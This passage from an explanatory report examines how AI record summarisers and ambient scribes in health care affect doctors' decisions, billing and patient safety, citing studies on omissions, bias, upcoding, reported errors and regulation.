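| Doctors tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctors tested for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last two rows matter most. About the same share of patients in each group turned out to have a clot, but doctors found fewer of them at the first visit when the nurse had mentioned heart failure. The mention therefore seems to have delayed some diagnoses. Psychologists call it anchoring when early information has too much influence on later judgments. But nurses did not mention heart failure at random. The patients for whom they mentioned it had more severe heart failure, and those patients may have described their symptoms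 to the doctor as heart failure too. Ly and colleagues adjusted for many such differences but could not rule out others. They suggest that doctors might anchor less if they first saw symptoms instead of a diagnosis, and designers of summaries could follow that advice.

An anchor can also be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that giving doctors the true frequency of a disease as a starting point can guide them well. If the breathless woman did have a clot, a summary that put her recent surgery first would help her doctor in a similar way.

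A summary's wording and choice of details can also vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council's records and made a male and a female version of each. Four AI models then summarised both versions. In one case, the summary by Google's Gemma listed the man's treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but its summary of the female version described the same events as a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma also tended to use "unable" for men where it used "requires assistance" for women. A care manager who read only the summaries might think the man needed help sooner.

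The pairs Rickman chose as examples differ more than average. On average, Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Both models date from 2024, and no care managers used the summaries to make decisions. The study is still useful because it distinguishes selective summarising from invention. A check for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones in nearly 30,000 summaries, so Gemma's differences came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on this research, concludes that choosing the model is a clinical decision. If so, a hospital's purchasing team takes part in that decision for every patient whose record the software summarises.

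Old suspicions can also reappear in summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* gives the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. An AI model may treat the remark as a sign that doctors are still considering a recurrence.

When the researchers added a tentative diagnosis to old hospital records, the main model included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always described the condition as only possible, so a check for overconfident wording would not have caught the added diagnoses. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem either. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses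 were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small, but it shows how a diagnosis that clinicians no longer suspect could still lead to more tests if it remains in the record.

### What doctors found missing

Kahl and colleagues tested the summarising tool that Epic builds into its record system. In August and September 2024, six emergency doctors and four primary care doctors at the University of California San Diego tried it on recent patients' records in a test environment. They rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and wrote comments on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments by subject.

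Praise was the most common kind of comment, with 71 instances. The most common fault was missing information, with 46 instances, compared with 20 of confusing content and five of invented or wrong information. In one serious omission, a summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes did. One of the five errors was also serious, because the summary described a patient's narrowed aortic valve as moderate when a heart clinic's note had called it severe. Doctors often consider replacing a severely narrowed valve but may simply monitor a moderately narrowed one.

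These counts are not error rates, because the doctors chose what to comment on. A doctor could report an omission only if she already knew the missing fact or went back to the notes, so there were probably more than 46 omissions. Some doctors rated a summary positively and then criticised it in the comments, which suggests that a hospital relying on thumbs-up ratings would miss some of the problems.

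The tool also used an old version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, that could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including its own output. Another 27 comments concerned such technical limits, which newer models have largely removed. But a larger capacity would not necessarily have kept the transplant assessment in the summary, since the model already had the note that mentioned it. Kahl and colleagues also blame Epic's use of the same instructions for every clinic. An emergency doctor and a family doctor look for different things in the same record, so a single summary cannot prioritize what each of them needs.

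In the British comparison, seven GPs wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a GP who had not written the record each produced a summary of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other GPs rated both summaries without being told which was which. The GPs' summaries scored slightly higher overall, with 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00. Raters thought the AI summaries were less likely to leave out important information but much more likely to include padding. They agreed that the summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for the GPs' versions and 40.5% for the AI ones.

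Differences in design partly explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Shemtob and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short, tidy record that fitted easily within its limits, and compared its work with that of busy humans. The doctors in San Diego had real charts and no human summary for comparison. Padding also matters, because a hurried reader may not reach the important sentence.

The blinding in the British study was weak, since raters correctly identified the author about 90% of the time, and the seven GPs were all co-authors of the paper. They found similar numbers of inaccuracies in both kinds of summary, 11 in the AI versions and 12 in the GPs'. One of the AI errors was a statement that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. The doctor had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat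 blood test had not yet been done. The next GP to read that summary might add a second drug even though no test had shown that the disease was getting worse.

### Summaries with links to their sources

Readers can check a summary more easily when it shows which note each statement came from. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built such summaries for heart failure patients in Boston. Specialists first listed what a doctor needs to know at admission, such as past heart procedures and the dose of any drug for excess fluid. GPT-4o then extracted those items from selected notes and wrote them up, with references at the end. The specialists can explain why they chose each topic, but the model still selects which details to extract.

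Eight doctors then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the full record for every patient and also the summary for about half, in an order the researchers varied. Accuracy was almost the same with the summary (86.7%) as without it (88.1%). The average time fell from 10.3 to 9.5 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors got about one answer in eight wrong even with the full record, so a summary does not have to be perfect to match ordinary practice.

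The doctors relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions overall and 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. To answer that last kind of question, a doctor has to be sure that no such reason appears anywhere in the record, which she can't confirm by following a link.

Some doctors also disregarded a whole summary after noticing seemingly minor inaccuracies. Verma and colleagues learned this from written feedback and did not measure how often it happened. This caution protects patients if a small error is a sign of worse ones, but otherwise the doctor loses a useful summary over a trivial mistake. It does not protect patients when a summary is accurate but omits the sore calf.

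A newer tool with links to its sources saved more time. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, software from Duke University that searches a patient's whole record and attaches a source to each claim in its answer. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five tasks and only the record for the other five, in random order. Scout cut the typical time per task from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior doctors who did not know which method had produced each piece of work rated the work done with Scout no worse, within a margin of half a point on an 11-point scale. But the researchers had told participants to verify Scout's answers, and a doctor in a crowded clinic may not do so.

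### How software can look for omissions

Developers have mostly built checks for invented content. The medical reference service epocrates describes a pilot at Stanford in which software drafted summaries of hospital stays overnight, checked them for hallucinations and linked every statement to a note. To find omissions, software has to identify which of the thousands of facts in a record belong in the summary.

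Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, obtained that judgment from doctors' past work. Their software checks summaries of a hospital stay, which form part of the discharge letter, and works in four steps:

1. An AI model compares old hospital notes with the summaries that doctors wrote from them, and marks each sentence in the notes according to whether the summary reflects its content.
2. A smaller model learns from these marks to predict which sentences a doctor would include. The team used 5,000 admissions and 2.9 million sentences.
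3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. An AI model checks whether the new AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and the software flags those it does not cover.

Two clinicians then reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 admissions. Of these 250, at least one clinician confirmed 141 as meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary, and both confirmed 71. When a general AI model judged the importance of every sentence instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 flags and both confirmed 17. The clinicians did not know which method had produced each flag. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

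In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians thought mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model than the one in San Diego, wrote all of them, so better models have not eliminated the problem. For half of the 141 confirmed omissions, though, only one clinician thought the fact belonged in the summary, so no software could have satisfied both clinicians on those facts.

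The result does not show what share of omissions OmitEHR finds, because measuring that would have required clinicians to read every admission in full, at about 580 sentences each. Lin and colleagues also gave the reviewers a short AI-written explanation with each flag, which may have influenced them, and did not mix in unimportant facts to check whether the reviewers would reject them. More fundamentally, OmitEHR learns what matters from what doctors at one hospital used to write, so if they habitually left out telephone calls about sore calves, the software will rank such calls low.

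### Whether a different summary leads to a different decision

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to different summaries of the same patient and recorded their decisions. The trials in Boston and at Duke measured speed and the quality of answers. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency doctors in San Francisco compared one-line summaries by AI and by doctors for 99 visits, but they rated the text without treating the patients. Goh and colleagues measured changes in decisions, but they gave doctors advice from AI rather than a summary of a record.

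A larger trial will not settle whether summaries steer decisions either. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a study that randomly assigns 284 outpatient doctors to Epic's summaries or their usual methods for 90 days, mainly to find out whether the tool reduces their mental workload. That is a reasonable question for a hospital about to buy the software, but a summary could reduce a doctor's workload by giving her fewer possibilities to think about.

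The missing experiment would be simple to design but would need far more participants than the trials so far. Researchers could show half of a group of doctors the summary that opens with heart failure and the other half the one that opens with surgery, and ask which test they would order first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one among veterans, 13.4% compared with 8.8%, researchers would need about 730 doctors in each group if each judged one case. Fewer would be enough if the case were a close call, because the summary could sway more of the doctors.

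## Whether diagnoses, orders and treatment change after adoption

Scribes have been in routine use long enough for researchers to compare what doctors do with and without them. Most researchers have compared time or money. Far fewer have examined whether patients received different diagnoses, tests or drugs. One of the few studies that did concerns depression.

### Depression at the annual check-up

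*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 annual primary care visits at two Massachusetts health systems. Doctors used an AI scribe in one of four equally sized groups of visits. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, race and any earlier diagnosis of depression. Every patient had a score on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

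A language model rated the severity of symptoms in each note on six dimensions of mental health. Notes from AI scribes scored highest on all six, but doctors recorded depression less often at those visits.

| Recorded at the visit | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression code | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Antidepressant prescription | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
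| Mental health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| At least one of these | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of at least one of these were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without one in the same period (95% confidence interval 5% to 28%). Castro and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less active when software does the writing, much as pilots lost proficiency after autopilot arrived.

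The figures give this idea only weak support. Nearly all of the gap is in codes, which are entries in the record rather than treatments. Compared with visits without a scribe in the same period, the AI group had 157 fewer depression codes, 42 fewer antidepressant prescriptions and one more referral. Neither the prescription difference nor the referral difference was statistically significant. Only 5% of patients scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, the usual threshold for moderate depression, so many of the codes in every group probably referred to past or well-controlled illness. A missing code could mean that the doctor overlooked a depressed patient, or only that nobody listed an old diagnosis again.

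The groups may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not see. They identified AI visits by the patient's recorded consent, and people who want to talk about their mood may be less willing to give it. In Healthwatch's poll of 4,039 British adults, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine check but only 28% when discussing mental health. Doctors also select visits, as in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study in which senior doctors decided patient by patient whether to switch the scribe on. If either kind of selection was common in Massachusetts, the AI group would have contained less depression regardless of the software's effect. The similar questionnaire scores count against this explanation. But despite the matching, 17% of the AI group had a depression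 code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of those without a scribe. The adjusted estimate accounts for that difference but not for differences between doctors, about whom the researchers had no data.

### Billing after adoption

American insurers pay for doctors' work in relative value units, which are higher for a complex visit than for a simple one. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They compared the change in adopters' billing with that of other doctors over the same weeks. This method, difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between doctors and any trend that affects them all.

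Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, which UCSF calculates as a 5.8% increase, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Extra appointments probably explain a good part of the increase, because adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week, while billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. A doctor would need about 45 visits a week to gain 1.81 units from that rise alone. The weekly and per-visit figures come from slightly different sets of visits, so the comparison is approximate.

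The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which strengthens the comparison, but some doctors may have taken up a scribe because they were about to see more patients. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra units reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the patient's condition justifies).

In its comparison across several institutions, Mass General Brigham reports a smaller gain of $167 a month for each clinician who adopted a scribe. That study did not assess note quality or patient outcomes, as ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out.

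Evidence about the number of diagnoses is weaker. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) collect several reports in *Policy brief*. In one, Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit after adopting Abridge's scribe, according to Abridge's website. These diagnoses raise payments under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive more public money for sicker members. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Dai and colleagues mention no comparison group for either result, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

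Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers more patients but has a weaker design. The company, which analyses the health care market, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

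Much of that period came before scribes were common, and the study includes no health systems without them for comparison. The billing rules also changed in 2021 to give less weight to the detail of the history and examination and more to the difficulty of the decision or the length of the visit. An earlier analysis by the same company found that the second-highest billing level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits across doctors' offices generally between 2018 and 2023. Scribes may have added to the trend, but the study can't show how much.

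### How a billing code becomes a diagnosis

The code behind an inflated bill can also affect the patient's later care. Some AI scribes search the patient's past records for potential diagnoses and suggest codes after the visit, according to ASPE, the policy office of the US health department. HLTH (2026) describes tools that look for billable conditions a doctor once mentioned but never formally listed. It says one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, more than four times what UCSF measured.

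Take an invented patient, a woman of 68 whose blood test last winter showed slightly poor kidney function while she was dehydrated. Her doctor wrote "possible chronic kidney disease, repeat test", and nobody repeated it. The remark could become a diagnosis in this way:

1. Before a visit about her shoulder, software finds the remark and suggests the code for chronic kidney disease.
2. The doctor accepts it, because the record does mention the disease and the clinic can bill for it.
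3. The code goes to the insurer and also onto the list of her conditions, without the word "possible".
4. Months later, another doctor sees kidney disease on the list, refuses her naproxen and lowers the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.
5. A record summary repeats the diagnosis to whoever sees her next, who now finds it in several places and has less reason to doubt it.

If her kidneys are healthy, she has lost a useful painkiller and may be taking too little of the other drug. If she does have kidney disease, the suggestion has protected her from a drug that could harm her. The next doctor can't tell which is true from the code alone but could find out with a repeat blood test, since doctors diagnose the disease only when signs of it last at least three months.

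Even accurate software could introduce many wrong codes. One developer reported accuracy above 95%, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. If exactly 95% of codes were right and errors were independent, nearly one in five visits with four codes would have at least one wrong code. A doctor or professional coder would remove some of these errors. No published study appears to have measured how often a suggested code changes a later decision.

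### Fuller records, upcoding or different care

Trilliant Health thinks that doctors used to bill for less work than they did. Its researcher Oakes told TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that they may have kept incomplete notes or feared prosecution for false claims. Dai and colleagues also think incomplete notes are common, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions. Insurers are more suspicious, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents many of them, studied AI and billing in maternity care and called for greater oversight, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*.

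If hospitals prefer scribes that support higher billing, each vendor has a reason to build one, and billing will rise everywhere without any agreement. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because unrelated health systems would have had to conspire, but billing can rise this way without a conspiracy. The rise need not involve fraud either, since a doctor can accept an unjustified code in good faith.

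Doctors may also be finding and treating more illness, perhaps because they listen better when they aren't typing. The following evidence would help tell the explanations apart.

| Evidence | Fuller records | Upcoding | Change in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | They discuss a condition the doctor already knew about | They barely mention the condition, or never do | The doctor explores a new problem |
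| Test results | Earlier results support the diagnosis | Results are normal or missing | New tests follow the visit |
| Later treatment | Continues as before | Continues as before | Starts, stops or changes |

More than one explanation may be true in the same clinic, and one can lead to another. Dai and colleagues point out that a fuller list of chronic conditions could prompt earlier treatment, so better records could eventually change care. A false code could also change care, as with the woman's kidneys.

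None of the billing studies links codes to recordings, test results and later treatment. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in the share of claims insurers refused, but this is weak evidence that the extra billing was justified. An insurer that audits a claim usually compares it with the note, and the two will agree even if the scribe has overstated the illness in the note.

Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Trilliant Health says the evidence for such checks already exists, because scribes create a digital record of every visit. But IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), which summarises an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most American institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio.

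Meanwhile, insurers have started to act without establishing the cause. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many higher-level claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the original level. Dai and colleagues fear an arms race in which clinics could respond with even longer notes, making it harder for the next doctor to find what matters.

### Errors traced to their consequences

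A London case shows most clearly how an AI summary can lead a health service to act. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes. It is not an ambient scribe. Annie's summary omitted the tonsillitis, gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, "Health City", and described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses.

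A member of staff reviewing the summary noticed the errors and corrected them, but was then distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The man was later invited to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. At a routine blood test, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they found the AI summary in his record. He said he had not been treated for diabetes or angina. Annie was registered as a Class I medical device at the time.

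Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist (Cockburn, 2026, *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, ABC News). After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read the specialist's letter to her GP, which stated that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The false explanation was more dangerous than the false drug history, because a GP who believed it might have stopped looking for the real cause of the bleeding.

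*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) adds that Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared the letter would damage her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine how the mention of mushrooms got into it and thought dictation or transcription had gone wrong. Nothing in either account suggests that the error changed her treatment.

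Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began its research after people told local branches about errors in their records. Its July 2026 findings draw on 44 stories from a survey open to anyone. One patient, a health professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another thought the letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones.

A press article of 31 August, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), describes further cases. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, after a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one of a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth recorded advice to continue Prozac,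 which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The false demyelination result reached the patient as a diagnosis, and the missing instruction could have left someone without migraine medicine. But none of these patients is known to have taken a wrong drug or missed a treatment because of the error. This is mildly reassuring, although people mostly learned of these errors because a patient or nurse noticed them, and someone harmed by an omission may never learn that anything was left out.

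*Off the Record* (2026), another Australian publication, drew press attention in August 2026. It is a discussion paper on potential harms, published on 28 July by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch. It finds that clinics are adopting scribes faster than regulation and their own checks can keep up. This supports more oversight but does not show how often scribes harm patients.

### Why incidents go uncounted

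An error is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it to the software and reports it to a body that collects such reports. Patients can notice errors only in what they read, and many don't know that an AI scribe was used. In a Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of people who had recently had an appointment were unaware of any AI scribing, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve it.

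Errors are hard to trace to the software. An NHS representative called the London error a "one-off case of human error", and the health professional who found a misdiagnosis was told it was a typo. Green's urologist could not say where the mushrooms came from. Most makers of scribes say they delete the audio straight after transcription, according to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*, so a patient who disputes a note often has only memory as evidence.

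There may also be no particular person or body to report errors to. In England, the maker of an AI scribe that is not a medical device has no duty under device law to report incidents. An official briefing released in the Australian Department of Health's *FOI 26-3154* (2026) acknowledges that many AI products, including scribes, fall outside the regulatory framework and have little oversight. Healthwatch wants practices to tell patients whom to contact about errors, and wants regulators to name the bodies that will handle problems.

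Anonymous surveys suggest that the published cases are a small fraction of the total. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of the 141 British GPs who used scribes said they saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications. The GPs had presumably caught most of these before signing, which would make them near misses rather than injuries. In other areas of care, hospitals usually want near misses reported because they show where the next injury is likely to happen.

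Researchers have not made up for the missing reports. A 2026 scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* examined 52 studies of AI scribes published since 2023, of which only four were randomised trials. According to Yesil's summary in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (2026), clinicians' satisfaction was consistently high, formal accuracy audits were rare, and almost no studies tracked errors in routine use or graded the harm they caused. The review proposes a checklist that would require accuracy tests before a scribe goes into use and safety monitoring afterwards.

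In one Spanish programme, an AI scribe spread from 2.7% to about 31% of outpatient consultations between September 2024 and December 2025, more than 2.3 million in all. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* concentrates on the usual measures of clinicians' experience, efficiency and how closely drafts matched final notes in meaning. With that many consultations, researchers could also look for fairly rare harms if they linked the notes to later diagnoses and admissions.

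### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign clinics to start using an AI scribe now or a year later. Randomly assigning individual visits would be cheaper, but doctors in the comparison group would read AI-written notes from earlier visits, so the trial would miss much of the effect those notes have on the next clinician who reads them.

Notes are not a reliable measure of whether care changed, because an AI scribe changes the record even when care stays the same. In Massachusetts, for example, more severe symptoms in the notes might have meant sicker patients or only fuller writing. A better trial would record consultations in both groups but give the scribe's drafts to doctors in only one. Doctors who did not know which group a recording came from would listen to it and list the problems that needed action. The researchers would then check which tests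 the patient had and which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. If patients say less when they are recorded, recording both groups would keep this from creating a difference between them, but the trial could not then measure the effect of recording.

Some patients in these studies should also see a second clinician, since an omission from the visit note does most harm to a reader who wasn't in the room. Researchers could use trained actors as patients. If an actor mentions chest tightness during a visit about a sore knee, then sees another doctor a month later, the researchers know what both doctors ought to pursue.

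The trial's outcomes for real patients should include delayed diagnoses, harm from medicines, emergency admissions and changes in symptoms. For depression, the trial could repeat the PHQ-9 after three months to show whether fewer codes meant worse care. A year of follow-up would be better than the UCLA trial's two months. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, which describes another 2026 review, reports that some clinicians do not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit.

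Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a scribe lowered the share of visits with a depression code from 11.9% to 8.8%, the unadjusted difference in Massachusetts. If doctors used the scribe at every visit, researchers would need about 1,500 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that doctors at UCLA used a scribe in about a third of visits, and that roughly 15% of those given one never tried it. Use in a third of visits would cut the average difference to a third, and researchers would then need about 15,000 visits in each group. They would need even more because patients of the same clinic tend to receive similar care. Detecting a change in serious harm would require a still larger trial, since serious harm is much rarer than a missing depression code.

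The Spanish programme has already covered far more visits than this, so the trial's size alone is not a good reason to skip it. Finding a comparison group may be harder. Castro and colleagues warn that scribes are spreading so fast that randomised trials may soon be largely impossible, and few clinics that already have the software will agree to give it up for a year.

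## Whether products keep to note-taking

A year-long trial would also need a scribe that doesn't change during the trial, but suppliers keep adding functions. Each addition tends to look like a small extension of the last. For example, a doctor whose scribe writes a summary would like it to fill in the codes too, and then the test requests.

### From transcript to order

The table applies seven functions to the man with the sore knee, in an order in which a scribe might gain them.

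| Function | What the software adds | In the knee consultation | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing, apart from mishearings | "A bit tight across the chest" | The GP, by correcting words |
| Summary | A choice of what matters, in new wording | "Chest tightness on exertion" | The GP, if she notices what is missing |
| Structured problem list | An entry that stays in view after the visit | "Chest tightness" under current problems | The GP, and later any colleague who edits the list |
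| Suggested codes | A standard label that computers can count | The code for osteoarthritis | The GP, a professional coder or an insurer |
| Reminders about missing questions | A view of what the GP should have asked | "Duration of chest tightness not recorded" | The GP, or the patient, who need not answer |
| Suggested diagnoses | An explanation that nobody voiced | "Consider angina" | The GP |
| Drafted orders | An action | An ECG request, ready to send | The GP, the department that receives it, or the patient |

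A supplier can truthfully say that the GP stays in charge, because she can refuse the software's contribution at every step, but refusing gets harder as the software moves from transcribing to making suggestions and drafting orders. She can correct a misheard word in a second, but she needs a reason to dismiss "consider angina", and she may have to explain herself later if she dismisses it wrongly. She might order a test mainly to avoid that. If the software has already drafted an order for an ECG, she has to decide against the test instead of deciding to request it.

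On the other hand, the GP can see a suggested diagnosis but not an omission from the note. A later function might even repair an omission, since a prompt that the note records nothing about chest symptoms could remind the GP of the patient's remark.

Britain's MHRA allows an administrative scribe to issue reminders but go no further. Australia's TGA sets nearly the same limit, but part of its guidance describes the permitted reminders more narrowly, as checks for "empty fields, incomplete forms, or missing administrative information". A reminder that the note lacks a duration for chest tightness might fit that description, but only if the template has a field for it.

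The codes also involve interpretation. The GP said "probably wear and tear", so even the code for osteoarthritis turns her words into a diagnosis and leaves out the "probably".

Medical reference answers can fall at different points in this sequence. The TGA does not treat software as a medical device if it only retrieves reference information, but does if it applies that information to a particular patient to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who asks her scribe for the usual dose of naproxen is using it as a textbook. If the scribe instead uses what was said in the consultation to suggest a treatment from the chest pain guideline unasked, it has already matched the guideline to that patient.

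### What products offered in 2026

*Ambient AI Tools*, a teaching module for clinicians, describes a market moving from "AI that listens" to "AI that acts". Suppliers are adding order entry, referral drafting and management of the doctor's inbox, all of which go well beyond note-taking. The module is a second-hand guide to these products.

OpenEvidence began as a search engine that doctors used to consult the medical literature, and later added a scribe called Visits. As the doctor and patient talk, Visits transcribes the conversation and brings up relevant guidelines. The doctor can then highlight a passage in the draft note to get suggestions based on guidelines, or have the software insert supporting evidence. Glass Health's product goes further and lists possible diagnoses during the consultation. Both companies openly offer decision support as part of their products.

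Microsoft's product shows the change more clearly. In the trial that began in November 2024, UCLA's researchers tested it as a scribe called DAX Copilot. In March 2026 Microsoft announced that more than 100,000 clinicians a month were using the successor, Dragon Copilot, which the company now presented as a "unified AI clinical assistant". According to *Ambient AI Tools*, Microsoft is also integrating OpenEvidence so that doctors can consult the literature in real time. The trial's results on documentation time and burnout are therefore weak evidence about the newer functions, though a hospital may well cite them when it buys the product.

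Other suppliers stay closer to record-keeping. DeepScribe, which focuses on cancer and heart clinics, includes billing codes, and Suki lets doctors navigate the patient record by voice. Abridge has more than 150 health systems as customers. It promotes its scribe with workload figures, such as a 61% reduction in cognitive burden, but also advertises the rise in recorded diagnoses at Riverside Health.

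Price competition probably encourages scribe companies to add functions. In February 2026 athenahealth, an American maker of electronic records, started including a scribe at no extra charge. *Ambient AI Tools* reports that most independent suppliers charged $200 to $600 per clinician per month, and that Epic's built-in scribe puts them under similar pressure. A company whose main product is now free elsewhere needs something else to sell, and advice on diagnosis is an obvious candidate. Heidi, an Australian company whose scribe handles more than two million consultations a week, plans AI agents for general practice, according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026).

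Demand comes from doctors as well. *Ambient AI Tools* advises newcomers to start with a product that combines notes and decision support, because the scribe then becomes "a clinical partner, not just a secretary". This is bad advice for newcomers who have not yet learned how often the notes are wrong, though the product's appeal is easy to see.

Some buyers still choose a narrower product. In November 2026 Canberra's public health service selected MedTalk AI for use in primary care, emergency departments, specialist clinics and allied health. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that the product drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, but does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. The care plans will need monitoring, because if the product fills a gap in the doctor's decisions with the usual care for the condition, it is recommending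 treatment rather than recording what the doctor decided.

### What British buyers could find out

A buyer who wants a product that only takes notes first has to find out what each product is. For *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers tried to do this from public information between 1 and 15 November 2025. They searched the web, NHS procurement sites, commercial catalogues and the MHRA's register for scribes marketed for health care that transcribed or summarised consultations.

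They identified 118 products. Nine claimed Class I status, and six of those claims could be verified. Many more products, 88 in all, had a statement about data protection, but the supporting documents were rarely available. For 51 products, a buyer had to contact the company or attend a demonstration to learn more. Another 46 were clearly available in Britain, 15 were not, and the availability of nine was unclear. These last four figures add up to 121 rather than 118, so the exact count is slightly uncertain.

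The low number of claims shows that a GP could seldom check a scribe's regulatory status on the company's website. It does not prove that more than a hundred companies were breaking the rules, because some products were not on sale in Britain, a few may have only transcribed, and a registered company might not have mentioned its status online. The survey also relied on marketing and did not test the software, so it can't show how many products suggested diagnoses. NHS England has since dropped the Class I requirement for plain summarisers, which removes one thing to check but makes it more important to know whether a product does anything else.

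NHS England's register of suppliers should make products easier to check, although the suppliers certify themselves. It opened with 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). NHS England's guidance also covers new functions added to an existing product, so a hospital should assess them much as it assessed the original scribe. The guidance is not meant for people who use a scribe outside their organisation's supervision, as many British GPs do.

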